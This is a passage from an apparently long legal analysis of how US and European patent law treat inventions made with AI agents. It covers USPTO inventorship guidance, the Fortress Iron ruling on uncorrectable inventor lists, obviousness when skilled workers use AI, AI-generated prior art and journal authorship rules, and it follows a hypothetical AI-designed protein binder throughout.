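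Officials were to apply this test to each claim separately. An inventor who shares a patent with others needs to have contributed to only one claim, but under the test every claim needed a significant contribution from at least one of the inventors. Someone who worked alone with an AI system therefore had to contribute significantly to every claim.

The USPTO added five guiding principles for deciding who is an inventor. Using an AI system does not negate a person's own contribution. Giving the system only a problem may not be enough to make someone an inventor, although a person could contribute significantly through a prompt built "to elicit a particular solution". Recognising that the output is an invention is not necessarily enough, particularly when any competent practitioner could see its properties and use, but significantly changing the output or successfully experimenting with it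 may be. People who design, build or train a system to solve a specific problem could be inventors of what it finds, but owning or overseeing a system does not make someone an inventor.

These principles rely heavily on "may" and "could", so the worked examples the USPTO published with them were more useful. One concerned a transaxle for a remote-controlled car. In IPKat's (2024) summary, the two people who invented the transaxle remained the inventors when a claim added another element. The engineer who had overseen the AI system's training but knew of no problem with transaxles was not an inventor.

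The USPTO's *Example 2* is much closer to the GM2A case. A professor, Marisa, wants a prostate cancer drug that binds a mutated receptor but not the normal one. Her colleague Raghu runs about 20,000 known compounds through a model that scores how strongly each should bind, and Marisa picks the six with the highest scores. Her postdoctoral fellow, Naz, makes and tests them. The best compound binds both forms of the receptor, so Marisa and Naz redesign it. They are the inventors of the redesigned molecule. Raghu is not an inventor, because formatting the inputs and sorting the scores took only ordinary skill. Lauren, who trained the scoring model for general use, is not an inventor either.

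In another version of the example, Raghu and Marisa build a model to modify promising compounds so that the body will absorb and tolerate them. The model outputs a new molecule, which Marisa makes, tests and recognises as the best candidate. Although the model had worked out the molecule's structure, the USPTO treated both of them as its inventors because the model was an "essential building block". This is hard to reconcile with *Amgen*, in which a strategy for finding a gene did not amount to conceiving its sequence. The USPTO's reasoning would not help the developers of a general-purpose agent, whose position is closer to Lauren's.

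### November 2025: conception alone

On November 28, 2025, the USPTO rescinded all of this guidance. The Pannu factors now apply only to joint inventorship among people. When one person works with an AI system, the USPTO wrote, "there is no joint inventorship question to analyze". Officials ask only whether that person conceived the invention under the ordinary test, which the AZT case set out. The person proves this by describing the invention in detail.

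The new notice is two pages long and has no examples. Bloomberg Government's *How Do You Characterize AI’s Contributions in Drug Discovery?* criticises the USPTO for ignoring the differences between AI models. Under the notice, a program that ranks existing compounds and one that generates new ones are both tools, no matter how much of the claimed molecule comes from them.

The change makes it easier for applicants to deal with the office. Examiners presume that the named inventors are the right ones, and applicants no longer have to measure their contribution against a machine's. But the wording is stricter in one respect. In 2024 a person needed only a significant share in the conception. Under the 2025 notice, a person working alone with an AI system has nobody to share the conception with, and so must have the complete idea. How strict this is depends on whether the person may get that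 idea by reading it on a screen.

### The protein binder at three levels of human input

Claim 1 of the company's patent covers any protein that has a particular amino acid sequence and binds GM2A. Suppose first that the employee gives the agent only the goal. In 2024 he would probably not have been an inventor. He had posed a problem, and there was little for him to recognise in a laboratory report that a protein binds its target. His best argument would have been the principle about successful experiments, since nobody knew which candidate would bind until they were tested, but the tests were routine and a contract laboratory ran them. Under the 2025 notice his instruction is still only a goal. By the time the company files, however, he has read the sequence, knows every feature of claim 1 and could order the protein from any supplier.

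Suppose that several candidates bind, and a chemist rejects the tightest binder because it has an oily patch that will probably stick to other proteins. She picks a weaker one that should be more selective. In the prostate cancer example, choosing the six highest scores counted towards Marisa's contribution, but the USPTO relied mainly on the redesign. Simply picking the highest scores would therefore not have been enough of a contribution in 2024, but the chemist's choice might have been, especially if she had then altered the molecule.

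Her reasons also help her under the 2025 notice. IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* argues that engineers who can explain why they preferred one candidate to the rest have, in effect, described the invention as fully as the law requires. The patent lawyers Jorge Goldstein and David Holman discuss some older authority for this in the law review IDEA (2026). In *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), the USPTO's appeal board held that the researcher who identified the active structure among several was its inventor, because nobody had conceived an active compound before. In *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), by contrast, a man who screened compounds and confirmed that one was active was not the inventor, because someone else had already thought of that structure. The chemist would rely on *Bergendahl*, since the agent cannot have conceived anything in the legal sense. A challenger would reply that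 the structure and a statement of what it was for were on her screen before she chose it.

Finally, suppose the chemist supplies the key structural idea by telling the agent which residues of GM2A the protein should touch and what fold it should have. In 2024 she would have had a strong case. Her doubts about whether the design would work would not have mattered. The Federal Circuit reaffirmed that rule in *Regents of the University of California v. Broad Institute* (2025), a dispute over CRISPR gene editing.

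The 2025 notice is less favorable to her because claim 1 is limited to a sequence, and before the agent answered, she had a fold and a set of contacts but no sequence. She had the fold and the residues in mind from the start, so she could seek a broader claim to any protein with that fold that touches those residues. That claim fits her contribution best, but it may also be the hardest to get, because the application would have to enable a skilled reader to make the whole family of proteins, which is difficult with only a few working examples.

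| What the person supplied | 2024 guidance | 2025 notice, if reading the output can be conception | 2025 notice, if it cannot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal only | Probably not an inventor | Inventor | Not an inventor |
| A reasoned choice among outputs | Uncertain, and stronger if she altered the molecule | Inventor | Uncertain, because a court might treat identifying the active structure as conception |
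| The key structural idea | Probably an inventor | Inventor | Inventor of a claim to the structural idea, perhaps not of a claim to the sequence |

### Is reading the answer conception?

The USPTO bases its view of AI systems as tools on the rule that inventors may use other people's ideas and aid. A person who supplies enough of the idea becomes a joint inventor, but the USPTO does not apply this limit to AI. An agent remains a tool however much of the idea it generates, although a human must still conceive the invention.

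The employee can argue that conception did happen in his mind. Once he has read the sequence, he has a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention, and the test does not expressly require the idea to start with him. The patent statute also defines an inventor as someone who "invented or discovered" the invention, and Lin became the inventor of the isolated gene for erythropoietin without devising its sequence. Courts have held that an accidental creation is not conceived until somebody recognises it, so recognition must contribute to conception.

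The employee also did not take the idea from anyone. In *Solvay v. Honeywell* (2010), which the USPTO cited in 2024, the Federal Circuit held that a company that learned of another's invention and appreciated its value had not conceived it. In that case another inventor already existed, whereas the GM2A binder has no inventor if the employee is not one.

An agent's answer may also be less complete than it looks. In Lee and colleagues' GM2A campaign, most of the designs they tested did not bind the target. When so many designs fail, someone still has to find out which protein is the invention. This argument is good for now, but it weakens as agents improve, and it may favour whoever planned and interpreted the tests over the person who typed the instruction.

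The objection is that if a colleague had emailed the employee the same sequence and explanation, the employee would have understood them equally well, but nobody would call him the inventor. Since his state of mind is the same in both cases, the test must also depend on where the idea came from. Courts have seldom needed to separate understanding an idea from originating it, because they were comparing one person's claim with another's. The employee proposed a problem and received the solution, and in *Ex parte Smernoff* (1982), which Goldstein and Holman cite, the USPTO's appeal board held that someone who merely proposes a problem is not necessarily an inventor.

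The USPTO's notice gives limited support to the same view. For patents on new plants, it requires the inventor to have both contributed to creating the plant and appreciated that it was unique. That rule comes from separate wording in the plant provisions, so it shows only that appreciation and creation are different things, not that other inventors need both.

The objection seems stronger when the agent supplied a complete answer and the person added nothing. If reading were enough, the inventor would be whichever employee opened the file first, as Abbott observed of his hypothetical battery report. It is much less clear that a court should reject as an inventor the chemist who chose a molecule for reasons of her own, or the one who specified its fold. They used the agent's ideas while working out their own, which is closer to what the law has always allowed.

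Goldstein and Holman's examples from drug discovery show how much depends on the details. In a 2025 study, people identified TNF, a protein that drives inflammation, as a promising target in a rare form of Castleman's disease, a disorder of the lymph nodes. Separately, an AI system ranked approved drugs as treatments for different diseases and put adalimumab first for this one. A patient who received it went into long-term remission. The two lawyers stress that the system picked one drug from some 24,000 approved products. But adalimumab blocks TNF, and only a handful of approved drugs do, so anyone who had already settled on that target could have reached adalimumab without much help.

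The antibiotic DN1 is a more difficult case. An AI system generated nearly 30 million structures and filtered them by criteria people had set. Researchers made and tested 22 compounds. They did not know DN1's structure until the system produced it. Goldstein and Holman acknowledge that they did not have the researchers' testimony, and a published paper rarely shows who chose what and why.

The method of making a molecule can also matter to inventorship. In *Falana v. Kent State University* (2012), a chemist who had developed a specific way of synthesising a group of compounds was a joint inventor of the compounds themselves. A contract laboratory can usually make a protein from its sequence by routine methods, so the sequence is nearly the whole invention. With a new small molecule, however, the agent might supply both the structure and the method of making it, and the human would then have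 conceived even less of the invention.

### The co-inventor nobody could find

Patent examiners will rarely have to decide who the inventors are, because they accept the names they receive. A competitor sued for infringement has much more reason to challenge those names, and since April 2, 2026, it has had a stronger precedent to rely on. In *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc.*, Judge Lourie (2026) wrote for the Federal Circuit that two patents on railings were invalid because the owner could not add a missing inventor. He also wrote *Amgen* and dissented in the AZT case.

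In 2013 Matthew Sherstad, the owner of the railing company Fortress, thought of selling vertical cable railing in preassembled panels. An employee, Kevin Burt, sketched the idea. The prototype was faulty because the cables rotated as workers tightened them. Two employees of a Chinese quality-control company, Hua-Ping Huang and Alfonso Lin, suggested changes that went into the final design. Fortress obtained two patents, which named only Sherstad and Burt as inventors. Huang left his job in 2016 and gave no contact details.

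Fortress sued a competitor, Digger Specialties, in 2021. During the lawsuit, Digger learned what Lin and Huang had contributed, and Fortress conceded that both were co-inventors. Fortress found Lin and added him to the patents, but it could not find Huang.

Section 256 of the patent statute lets the USPTO correct such an error by certificate if all the parties and owners apply, and lets a court order the correction "on notice and hearing of all parties concerned". Fortress asked for a court order and argued that Huang was not a party concerned, because being named could only benefit him. Lourie replied that nobody knew whether being named would benefit Huang, and that inventorship has legal and financial consequences that a person is entitled to contest. The court could not make the correction without notice to Huang.

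Fortress also argued that its patents were still valid because they named at least one true inventor. Section 101 provides that "whoever invents" something may obtain a patent. Lourie read those words together with section 100(f), which defines the inventor of a joint invention as "the individuals collectively" who made it, and concluded that "whoever" means all of them. He found further support in section 256, under which omitting an inventor does not invalidate a patent if the owner can correct the error, which implies that the patent is invalid if the owner cannot.

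Fortress's last argument was that Congress had removed the penalty for a wrong list of inventors when it repealed section 102(f), which had denied a patent to anyone who "did not himself invent" the subject matter. Lourie disagreed, because courts had invalidated patents for missing inventors before that section existed. The court held that a patent is invalid if it lists its inventors incorrectly and the owner cannot lawfully correct it, and Fortress lost both patents because they omitted a man whose contribution it had never disputed.

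### From a missing person to no person

Lawyers quickly applied the ruling to AI. The law firm Volpe Koenig reasons that if an AI system were a joint inventor, every patent that left it out would contain an error that nobody could correct, because the system is not an individual. The firm concludes that courts have to treat AI as a tool. Goldstein and Holman call the same combination of rules a "structural trap".

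This does not work as an argument about missing inventors. Under section 100(f) inventors are individuals, and under *Thaler v. Vidal* individuals are human beings. The definition that prevents the owner from adding the agent also means that no inventor is missing from the list. The argument works only if the agent counts as an inventor when somebody looks for omissions but not when the owner tries to correct them. Huang, unlike the agent, was a person with rights that a court might affect.

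The patent is at risk because it names the employee as inventor. Section 256 also covers the error of "naming persons who are not inventors". If the employee did not conceive the GM2A binder, naming him was such an error. In an ordinary dispute, the owner would replace him with the person who did. But as Tenenbaum (2026) notes in *Who Invented That?*, nobody can name an AI system as inventor, even if it made a patentable contribution. The company would have to remove the employee's name and would have no one to name instead. A court that followed the wording of Lourie's holding would then find the patent invalid.

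A court would probably not accept Congress's repeal of section 102(f) as a defense for the company. Lourie described that section as denying patents to people who had not invented anything, but his holding covers incorrect lists of inventors in general, and section 101 still offers a patent only to someone who invents or discovers. *Fortress Iron* does not settle the question, though, because it concerned a missing inventor rather than a false one.

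The chemist who supplied the fold is in a different position because she and the agent both made real contributions. When two people each supply half of an idea, the law combines their halves and treats them as joint inventors, but it does not combine a person's half with an agent's in the same way. Goldstein and Holman conclude that where the agent supplied a significant part, her conception is incomplete and the patent is at risk. Under the USPTO's 2024 approach, her significant contribution would have been enough, and the cases on using other people's ideas and help also support her. It would be strange if she lost a patent that she could have shared with a human helper, but the wording of the conception test makes that possible.

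A challenger would also need clear and convincing evidence, which Digger did not have to produce because Fortress conceded who the inventors were. According to IPWatchdog, a record with too little evidence to show who conceived an invention also cannot prove that the named inventor did not. In *Board of Education v. American BioScience* (2003), which Goldstein and Holman discuss, the Federal Circuit restored two inventors to a patent on cancer drugs because there was no evidence that the idea for the claimed compounds had come from anyone else.

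Such evidence may be easy to find when an agent did the research. Hess and the catheter doctors had to rely on memories of conversations from years earlier. A research agent may leave a log that begins with the employee's one-line instruction and ends with the complete sequence, and the competitor can demand that log in the lawsuit. The standard of proof protects a chemist who discussed ideas with an agent for weeks far better than it protects the employee. It also applies only in litigation, so a firm considering a licence can decline to pay for a patent whose inventor cannot explain what he invented.

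### Whether one claim can bring down the others

Most patents have many claims, and an agent may have supplied the idea for only some of them. Under the USPTO's 2024 guidance, a patent's inventorship was improper if even one claim lacked a significant human contribution. The 2025 notice contains no such rule, but the law firm Fox Rothschild reads it as still requiring a human inventor for each claim.

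商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), a Taiwanese news article, reports a warning from the law firm Nixon Peabody that, after *Fortress Iron*, one claim without a human inventor might act as a "poison pill" and invalidate all the other claims in a granted patent.

The opinion in *Fortress Iron* does not go that far. Lourie did not discuss individual claims, and nobody suggested that any part of the railing lacked a human inventor. A missing co-inventor affects the whole patent because a person who contributes to one claim belongs on the patent and presumptively owns a share of all of it. An AI agent, by contrast, owns nothing. If the chemist conceived claims 2 and 3 but not claim 1, she is the right person to name on the patent, and only claim 1 is defective. Under section 253, the invalidity of one claim does not invalidate the others. That section seems a better guide than *Fortress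 Iron*, though a challenger could reply that section 256 refers to the validity of "the patent" and not of a claim.

Claim 1 covers the protein itself, while claims 2 and 3 cover only a medicine containing it and a method of treating patients with it. Losing claim 1 would let competitors sell the protein for laboratory research, even if claims 2 and 3 survived. Those claims may also be at risk, because each includes the sequence, and a person who merely added "in a medicine" to the agent's protein would have contributed only common knowledge among pharmacists.

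No American court appears to have decided whether a patent claim is valid if an AI system conceived it. The judges in *Thaler v. Vidal* did not discuss conception, as Foley & Lardner (2022) noted. By mid-November 2026, according to 商傳媒, judges had still not addressed the USPTO's approach of treating AI as a tool. The USPTO cannot settle the question itself, because its guidance does not bind courts and a later director can withdraw it, as happened to the 2024 version.

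### Letting the owner file

Goldstein and Holman want Congress to replace "individual" in the definition of an inventor with "inventive entity", repeal the section that requires applicants to name inventors and requires inventors to swear an oath, and let the legal or equitable owner of an invention apply for the patent. They considered a smaller change that would bar courts from invalidating a patent claim because an AI system had conceived it, but rejected it because people who don't qualify as inventors might then exaggerate what they had done.

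The two lawyers predict that without reform companies will keep more discoveries secret and invest less in new drugs. They cite the high cost of drug development but no evidence that doubts about inventorship have stopped a project. They acknowledge that secrecy is harder in this field than in most, because companies have to disclose a good deal to regulators before they can sell a drug.

The proposal would protect a patent from the kind of challenge that defeated Fortress. It would let the owner of an invention file for a patent, but it does not explain how anyone comes to own an invention that no person made. At present the company gets its right to the GM2A binder from an employee. If the agent's developer also claimed the binder because its system had designed it, the amended statute would not settle which of them owned it, and they would have to look to the terms under which the company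 had used the agent.

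## Obviousness when skilled people work with AI, 2019–2026

A patent application must name the right inventor, and the invention must also be non-obvious. An application can fail for obviousness whoever the inventor was, as Thaler's did in India. Examiners and judges ask whether the invention would have been obvious to a person skilled in the art, an imagined practitioner of ordinary ability who knows the relevant prior art. If real practitioners now work with AI agents, examiners and judges may have to assume that the imagined practitioner does too, and much of what an agent finds could then be obvious.

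### The American test

Section 103 of the US patent statute bars a patent if the claimed invention as a whole would have been obvious to a person of ordinary skill before the filing date. In *Graham v. John Deere* (1966), the Supreme Court set out the facts to establish first. The USPTO's *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists them as the scope and content of the prior art; the differences between the prior art and the claim; the level of ordinary skill in the field; and any objective evidence, such as commercial success, a long-felt need or the failure of others. Obviousness is a question of law based on those facts.

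Courts set the level of skill by considering the problems in the field, earlier solutions to them, how fast the field moves, how sophisticated its technology is and how educated its workers are. The parties dispute the level because more things are obvious to a more skilled person. In *Everything Is Obvious* (2019), Abbott describes a dispute over catalysts for oil refining. The patent owner's expert proposed a bachelor's degree and two or three years' experience, the other side's expert proposed a doctorate and several years' experience, and the judge settled on a master's degree.

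Most inventions combine things that already existed, so an examiner also has to explain why a skilled person would have put them together. The Federal Circuit used to require a teaching, suggestion or motivation in the prior art, partly because any combination looks easy once someone has described it. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), about an adjustable car pedal with an electronic sensor, the Supreme Court rejected that as the only test. It described the skilled person as someone of "ordinary creativity, not an automaton". An invention can be obvious because it was obvious to try, meaning people had a known need and a limited number of identified, predictable options, and could reasonably expect one to succeed.

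Section 103 ends with the rule that "the manner in which the invention was made" does not negate patentability. An examiner therefore cannot reject the GM2A binder just because an agent designed it in an afternoon. But the rule concerns how the actual inventor worked, and does not specify which tools the imaginary skilled person is assumed to have.

### The problem-and-solution approach

The European Patent Office (EPO) has a more fixed procedure, which Gierse, Buchheim and colleagues describe in four steps in *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*. The examiner (1) chooses the closest prior art, (2) identifies the features that distinguish the claim from it, (3) works out the objective technical problem those features solve, and (4) considers whether the claimed solution would have been obvious to a skilled person who started from that prior art and faced that problem.

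The EPO assumes a skilled person who has average ability, access to all the prior art and the means for routine experiments, but who does not innovate. To find an invention obvious, the examiner has to show that this person would have reached it, not just that they could have. Two documents may be combined only if doing so would have been obvious to the skilled person at the time of filing, according to *D. Inventive step* in the EPO's digest of case law. The statement of the problem must not hint at the solution.

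For claim 1 of the company's patent, the closest prior art might be a paper on the structure of GM2A. The distinguishing feature is the new amino acid sequence, and the objective problem is to provide a protein that binds GM2A. The employee gave the agent this problem in almost the same words, so the European procedure ends with a question that someone could now put to an AI agent.

British courts usually follow four steps from *Pozzoli v BDMO* (2007). They identify the skilled person and that person's common knowledge, identify the inventive concept, determine how it differs from the prior art, and ask whether those differences would have been obvious to the skilled person without knowledge of the invention.

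### Abbott's argument

Abbott argues from the purpose of the obviousness requirement, which is to limit patents to advances that ordinary work would not have produced anyway, because patents restrict competition. The skilled person stands for the average worker in a field. If that worker gets results by giving a problem to an inventive machine (one whose contribution would qualify a human as an inventor), Abbott considers those results ordinary work.

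His first proposal, a modest one, is for courts to add "technologies used by active workers" to the factors that determine the level of skill. Once inventive machines became the standard means of research in a field, or on a particular kind of problem, the skilled person would be such a machine or somebody using one. Because a machine can search everything, he would also drop or loosen the rule that limits the prior art for obviousness to the inventor's field and whatever bears on the inventor's problem.

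The bar would then rise with each generation of machines. For a while a firm could still patent an unusual insight, the output of a machine better than the standard one, or a result that depended on private data. Abbott argues that everything might eventually be obvious to commonly used computers, and patents would then end unless legislators changed the criteria. He doesn't regard this as a disaster, since society may not need patents as an incentive once invention is routine. His earlier argument for recognising AI inventors relied on that incentive, but the two positions are consistent if they describe different periods.

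He suggests a practical test based on reproducibility. The decision-maker would choose the machine or machines that best represent the field, give them the public data available at the time and perhaps a day, and see whether they produced the invention. Where two systems dominated a field, he would prefer to refuse a patent only if the invention was obvious by the standard of both. Applicants would have to tell the patent office when a machine had done an inventor's work, so that officials could learn how common this was.

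Abbott thought AI would be able to compete with human inventors in every field in perhaps 25 years. The protein binders of 2026 suggest that his argument matters sooner than he expected.

### Objections to a machine standard

The Intellectual Property Owners Association's *IPO Comments on Impact of AI on Prior Art and PHOSITA* (2024) argue that obviousness depends on a human mind of ordinary skill. (PHOSITA is the American abbreviation for a person having ordinary skill in the art.) The association, whose members include large drug and technology companies, cites a 1985 ruling that the skilled person does not undertake to innovate, even by "patient, and often expensive, systematic research". An agent's search is systematic, but if it costs a few dollars and every laboratory does it, it is closer to looking something up than to the research those judges had in mind. Romm (2021), in *Putting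 the Person in PHOSITA*, also defends a human standard.

In *Flash of Inspiration*, Perritt (2026) defends patents on different grounds. He accepts that the skilled person may come to have AI, and that AI will make the products of methodical experiment obvious, but he argues that sudden insights will remain non-obvious because AI cannot have them. This comes close to reviving the "flash of genius" test that Congress abolished in 1952, although Perritt is concerned with whether anybody could have predicted the result, not with the inventor's state of mind. The larger weakness is that a legal standard based on this assumption about AI would fail as soon as a model had an insight that nobody could have predicted.

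Unequal access to AI is a more serious problem. A university group might spend three years finding a molecule that a rich company's agent could have produced in a day. Under Abbott's standard, the group could lose its patent because of a machine it could not afford. Existing law is already harsh in this way, because it treats the skilled person as knowing publications that no real inventor has read. The association would count only tools that people in the field could obtain and often used when the applicant filed. That seems right, and Abbott's standard also depends on ordinary use rather than on the best machine in existence.

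The last sentence of section 103 is a weaker objection to Abbott's standard than it may seem. He would apply the same standard to a chemist who worked by hand and to one who used an agent, so he does not penalise anyone for how they invented. It is a much stronger objection to some of the comments the USPTO received in 2023, which proposed treating an AI system's contribution as obvious, either automatically or unless the applicant proved otherwise.

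Ni (2026) argues in *The Struggling Hypothetical* that neither keeping nor adjusting the skilled-person standard will work for long in AI-assisted drug research, because nobody can say which AI model is the average one. He would eventually replace non-obviousness for the resulting drugs with "inventive commercial viability", which the FDA would help the USPTO assess. But companies usually file for patents before preclinical research begins, when there is little evidence of whether a molecule will become a product.

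### The same binder, judged three ways

Suppose the company files its application on March 1, 2026, with claim 1 limited to one amino acid sequence that binds GM2A.

A protein chemist without AI knows the target's structure and the standard laboratory methods, and might find some binder by screening a large library. But nothing in the prior art leads her to this sequence, and a protein of 100 amino acids has about 10<sup>130</sup> possible sequences. Claim 1 is therefore probably non-obvious in the United States, where examiners generally need a reason why a skilled person would arrive at the particular structure.

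With a public agent in common use by February 2026, she types in the problem, gets 30 candidates and sends them to a contract laboratory. If each candidate independently has about a one-in-ten chance of binding, as the designs in Lee and colleagues' campaign did, the chance that at least one binds is 1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or about 96 percent. She can reasonably expect to find a binder, although she has no reason to expect any particular candidate to bind and would almost certainly not get the company's sequence.

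Patent offices differ in how much weight they give the sequence. The EPO's examination guidelines already treat another antibody against a known target as obvious if routine techniques produced it and it has no surprising effect, even though nobody could have predicted its sequence. The same reasoning would threaten claim 1 if designing binders with an agent became routine. A broader claim to any designed protein that binds GM2A would be hard to defend at either office, because the chemist would very likely have made a protein it covers.

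Carpmaels' *AI and inventive step* (2026) doubts that the EPO has reached this point and considers it unclear whether AI is yet a routine tool in biotechnology and drug research. It adds that a skilled person might have used the model differently or picked another candidate, and that examiners will probably treat a model's prediction like other computer data, as useful but seldom decisive without experiments. These arguments are good for a single prediction but weaker when an agent supplies a batch that a laboratory can test cheaply. Carpmaels accept that a lower "try-and-see" threshold may apply when testing is easy.

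Finally, suppose a competitor reruns the model instead of relying on the imaginary chemist. Language models usually generate each piece of their output partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary, and a number called the seed fixes the random choices. If the competitor copies the seed, prompt and settings from the company's log, the exact sequence may appear on the first attempt. That would show only that the company's run can be repeated, because the model might never produce the sequence again with a new seed.

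The number of runs matters just as much. If a model gives a certain answer with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 0.1 percent, that chance is 63 percent for a thousand runs and more than 99 percent for five thousand. A competitor with enough computing power could "prove" almost anything obvious by running the model until the answer appeared. A fair test would need to limit the runs to what a chemist would really have done and report every failure. New uses for old drugs are more exposed to this challenge than new proteins, because a model that chooses from a list of approved drugs may well choose the same one nearly every time.

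The test can also be unreliable if the model is too recent. A model released in June 2026 was not available to the chemist, and it may have learned the answer from the company's own paper. The Intellectual Property Owners Association would require that the model, its training data and anything it consulted all predate the filing. For an agent, this means freezing its search tools and databases too, because an old model with internet access could find the paper. Gierse and colleagues point out that people can archive and rerun openly released models, such as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. The version of a company's hosted model that existed at the time may no longer be available.

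Even if the model is perfectly preserved, the question put to it contains some hindsight, because an examiner works out the objective problem only after reading the patent. The chemist of February 2026 might have been looking for a small molecule or working on another target. A prompt that names GM2A and asks for a protein already includes two of the inventor's choices, and one that also names the binding site reveals more. Gierse and colleagues think a skilled person might still use a model at this step, since the problem is supposed to contain no pointer to the solution, but they recognise that nobody had asked the model that question at the time.

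### What the offices and courts have done

The USPTO first asked the public about AI and the skilled person in 2019. According to its report the next year, some respondents thought AI irrelevant because a machine is not a person, many expected its growing use to affect the standard, and others warned that it had not yet reached every field. In 2024 the office asked 15 questions, including how to tell which AI tools are in common use and whether AI changes what is obvious to try. The Intellectual Property Owners Association replied that existing law could handle these issues case by case, with more training for examiners and no new statute.

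The USPTO does not appear to have issued guidance on the skilled person's use of AI since then. It turned instead to inventorship and its own AI tools. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026) describes a pilot program, launched in October 2025, that gives applicants the results of an AI prior art search before examination.

Ni reads the Federal Circuit's decision in *AliveCor v. Apple* (2025) as endorsing the view that the skilled person has access to machine learning. The case concerned wearable heart monitors, and some claims covered machine learning as part of the device. Assuming that an engineer knows how to build machine learning into a monitor is a smaller step than assuming that a chemist hands the whole research problem to an agent.

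The best-known EPO ruling on AI answers concerns the meaning of a claim. In a dispute over a spinning machine, the patent owner Rieter submitted ChatGPT's answers about terms in its patent, according to Hogan Lovells' *ChatGPT is not a proxy for the skilled person*. The board revoked the patent on May 14, 2025. According to IPPT's *ChatGPT cannot be considered representative of the skilled person*, the board held that such answers do not represent the skilled person's understanding because they rest on unknown training data and depend on context and the exact wording of the question. Using an archived model with known dates would address only part of that objection.

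According to Gierse and colleagues, the prevailing view in the fall of 2025 was that the EPO's skilled person did not yet routinely use generative AI. In January 2026 an EPO judge said that the threshold for obviousness might have to change as the technology spreads (Clarke-Williams, 2026, *European Patent Office judge says AI could force change in obviousness threshold*). Marks & Clerk's *2026 EPO Guidelines* describes AI changes to the office's 2026 guidelines, but these concern how fully an applicant must disclose the mathematics and training data behind an AI invention, not obviousness. No British court appears to have ruled on whether the skilled person uses AI, and the patent attorneys at Keltie were still asking whether the threshold had changed.

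### AI-generated publications as prior art

AI can also make an invention unpatentable by describing it first. Sterne Kessler's *Top 5 potential implications of AI generated prior art on patent law* (2024) gives the example of All Prior Art, a website that generates millions of variations on published patent claims, and warns that AI systems can produce vast numbers of molecular structures in the same way. The company's protein could be unpatentable for this reason if somebody had posted a billion machine-generated protein sequences in 2025 and the company's was among them.

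The US statute covers anything in a printed publication or "otherwise available to the public", and does not mention a human author. The publication must be accessible, meaning that an interested person of ordinary skill could find it with reasonable diligence. The Intellectual Property Owners Association argues that huge unsupervised collections often fail this test because nobody would expect to find anything useful in them. This argument is persuasive for millions of paragraphs of near-nonsense, but much less so for sequences, since a chemist can search an indexed database for an exact match in seconds.

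An earlier publication destroys a claim's novelty only if it is also enabling, meaning that a skilled reader could make the thing it describes. American examiners presume that it is, and the applicant has to show otherwise. The association says applicants may do so without evidence if the text is plainly unworkable, and it wants examiners to learn how often this is true of machine-generated text. To make a protein, though, a laboratory may need only the sequence. In *In re Gleave* (2009), the Federal Circuit held that a bare list of short stretches of a gene could anticipate claims to molecules on the list, even though it did not indicate which would be useful. A mechanical list can therefore defeat a claim to a compound, but defeating a claim to a method of treatment would take more than the sequence.

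For obviousness, the USPTO follows a looser rule, under which even a description of something that does not work is prior art for whatever it teaches. The EPO has relaxed its rule for products. In decision G 1/23, its Enlarged Board accepted that a product the public can obtain is prior art even if nobody can fully reproduce it (Just Patent Law, 2026). The decision does not cover a hallucinated molecule that exists only in a text.

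An answer in a private chat is not prior art, because the public never had access to it. It may still create a duty to disclose information to the USPTO. In *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS* (an IDS is the form on which applicants list relevant documents), Akopyan (2026) explains that the duty arises from the information the applicant received in the exchange, not from the use of AI. If the agent mentions an earlier paper that describes nearly the same binder, the company cannot withhold the paper just because a machine found it.

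### When one log supports two attacks

Suppose the company sues a competitor, which obtains the agent's log. The log records one typed sentence, 40 minutes of computing, 30 candidates and an order for routine tests. The competitor can use the log to argue that the employee conceived nothing. It can also argue that the solution was obvious because an ordinary employee with a public agent solved the problem in under an hour.

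The company's best answer to each argument makes the other argument harder to answer. It can defend the employee's inventorship by calling the agent an ordinary tool, which is the USPTO's view. But the skilled person would also use a tool found in every laboratory, which makes the binder easier to call obvious. The company can defend the binder as non-obvious by showing that the agent did something exceptional, but that draws attention to how little the employee did.

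The two arguments are still legally separate, as the AZT decision made clear. In Thaler's most recent European case, *T 0528/25*, the board confirmed that an invention developed with AI can involve an inventive step. One quick success also proves little about what others would have got from the same agent. The evidence of obviousness is much stronger if another firm gave its agent a similar instruction that month and found the same thing, because American courts can treat near-simultaneous invention as a sign of obviousness.

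Carpmaels see an advantage in AI tools that a skilled person could not routinely use, and advise applicants who rely on public models to emphasise anything unusual in how they used them. A large company with its own private model and data may therefore find it easier to prove that its molecule was not obvious, but harder to identify a person who conceived it. Examiners will seldom see which AI tools an applicant used or how, because drug patents do not have to disclose how anyone found the compound. Even companies devoted to AI drug discovery usually leave this out, according to IPKat's *Are AI-discovered drug patents blocking innovation* (2025).

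The chemist who rejected the tightest binder because of its oily patch has a better record on both points. Her choice is evidence that she formed her own idea of the invention, but it does not make the molecule non-obvious if any competent chemist would have made the same choice. Data showing that the weaker binder is unexpectedly selective would be better evidence of non-obviousness. Ni also recommends relying on surprising improvements in other properties, although he expects this strategy to become less effective as models learn to predict them.

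Agents could also help her enable her broader claim, which covers a whole family of proteins. If the skilled person has an agent, a few working examples might be enough, and the Intellectual Property Owners Association agrees that access to AI can count when a patent office decides how much experimentation is too much. But if she argued that the skilled person has an agent for enablement, she could hardly deny it when the examiner assessed obviousness.

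## Authorship rules for papers written by or with AI, 2023–2026

Under patent law, a person must have had the idea for the company's GM2A binder to count as its inventor. Journals also require an author to be able to approve the paper before publication and answer questions about it afterwards. Since 2023, they have relied on this requirement to refuse AI systems as authors.

### Why journals refused AI authors

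The argument is older than ChatGPT. Yampolskiy (2019), in *The sounds of science*, argued that a machine could be a co-author only if it could benefit from the credit and take moral responsibility for the work's flaws, so it made no sense yet to list one. He still wanted authors to acknowledge AI, because readers who don't know that a black box produced a result cannot tell how it was obtained or verified.

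Within months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, several papers listed it as a co-author. According to Chemistry World, the Science family of journals responded in January 2023 by banning text from such programs. Nature allowed researchers to use the tools but not to name them as authors. Its publisher, Springer Nature, explained in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that authorship "carries with it accountability for the work", which nobody can effectively apply to a language model.

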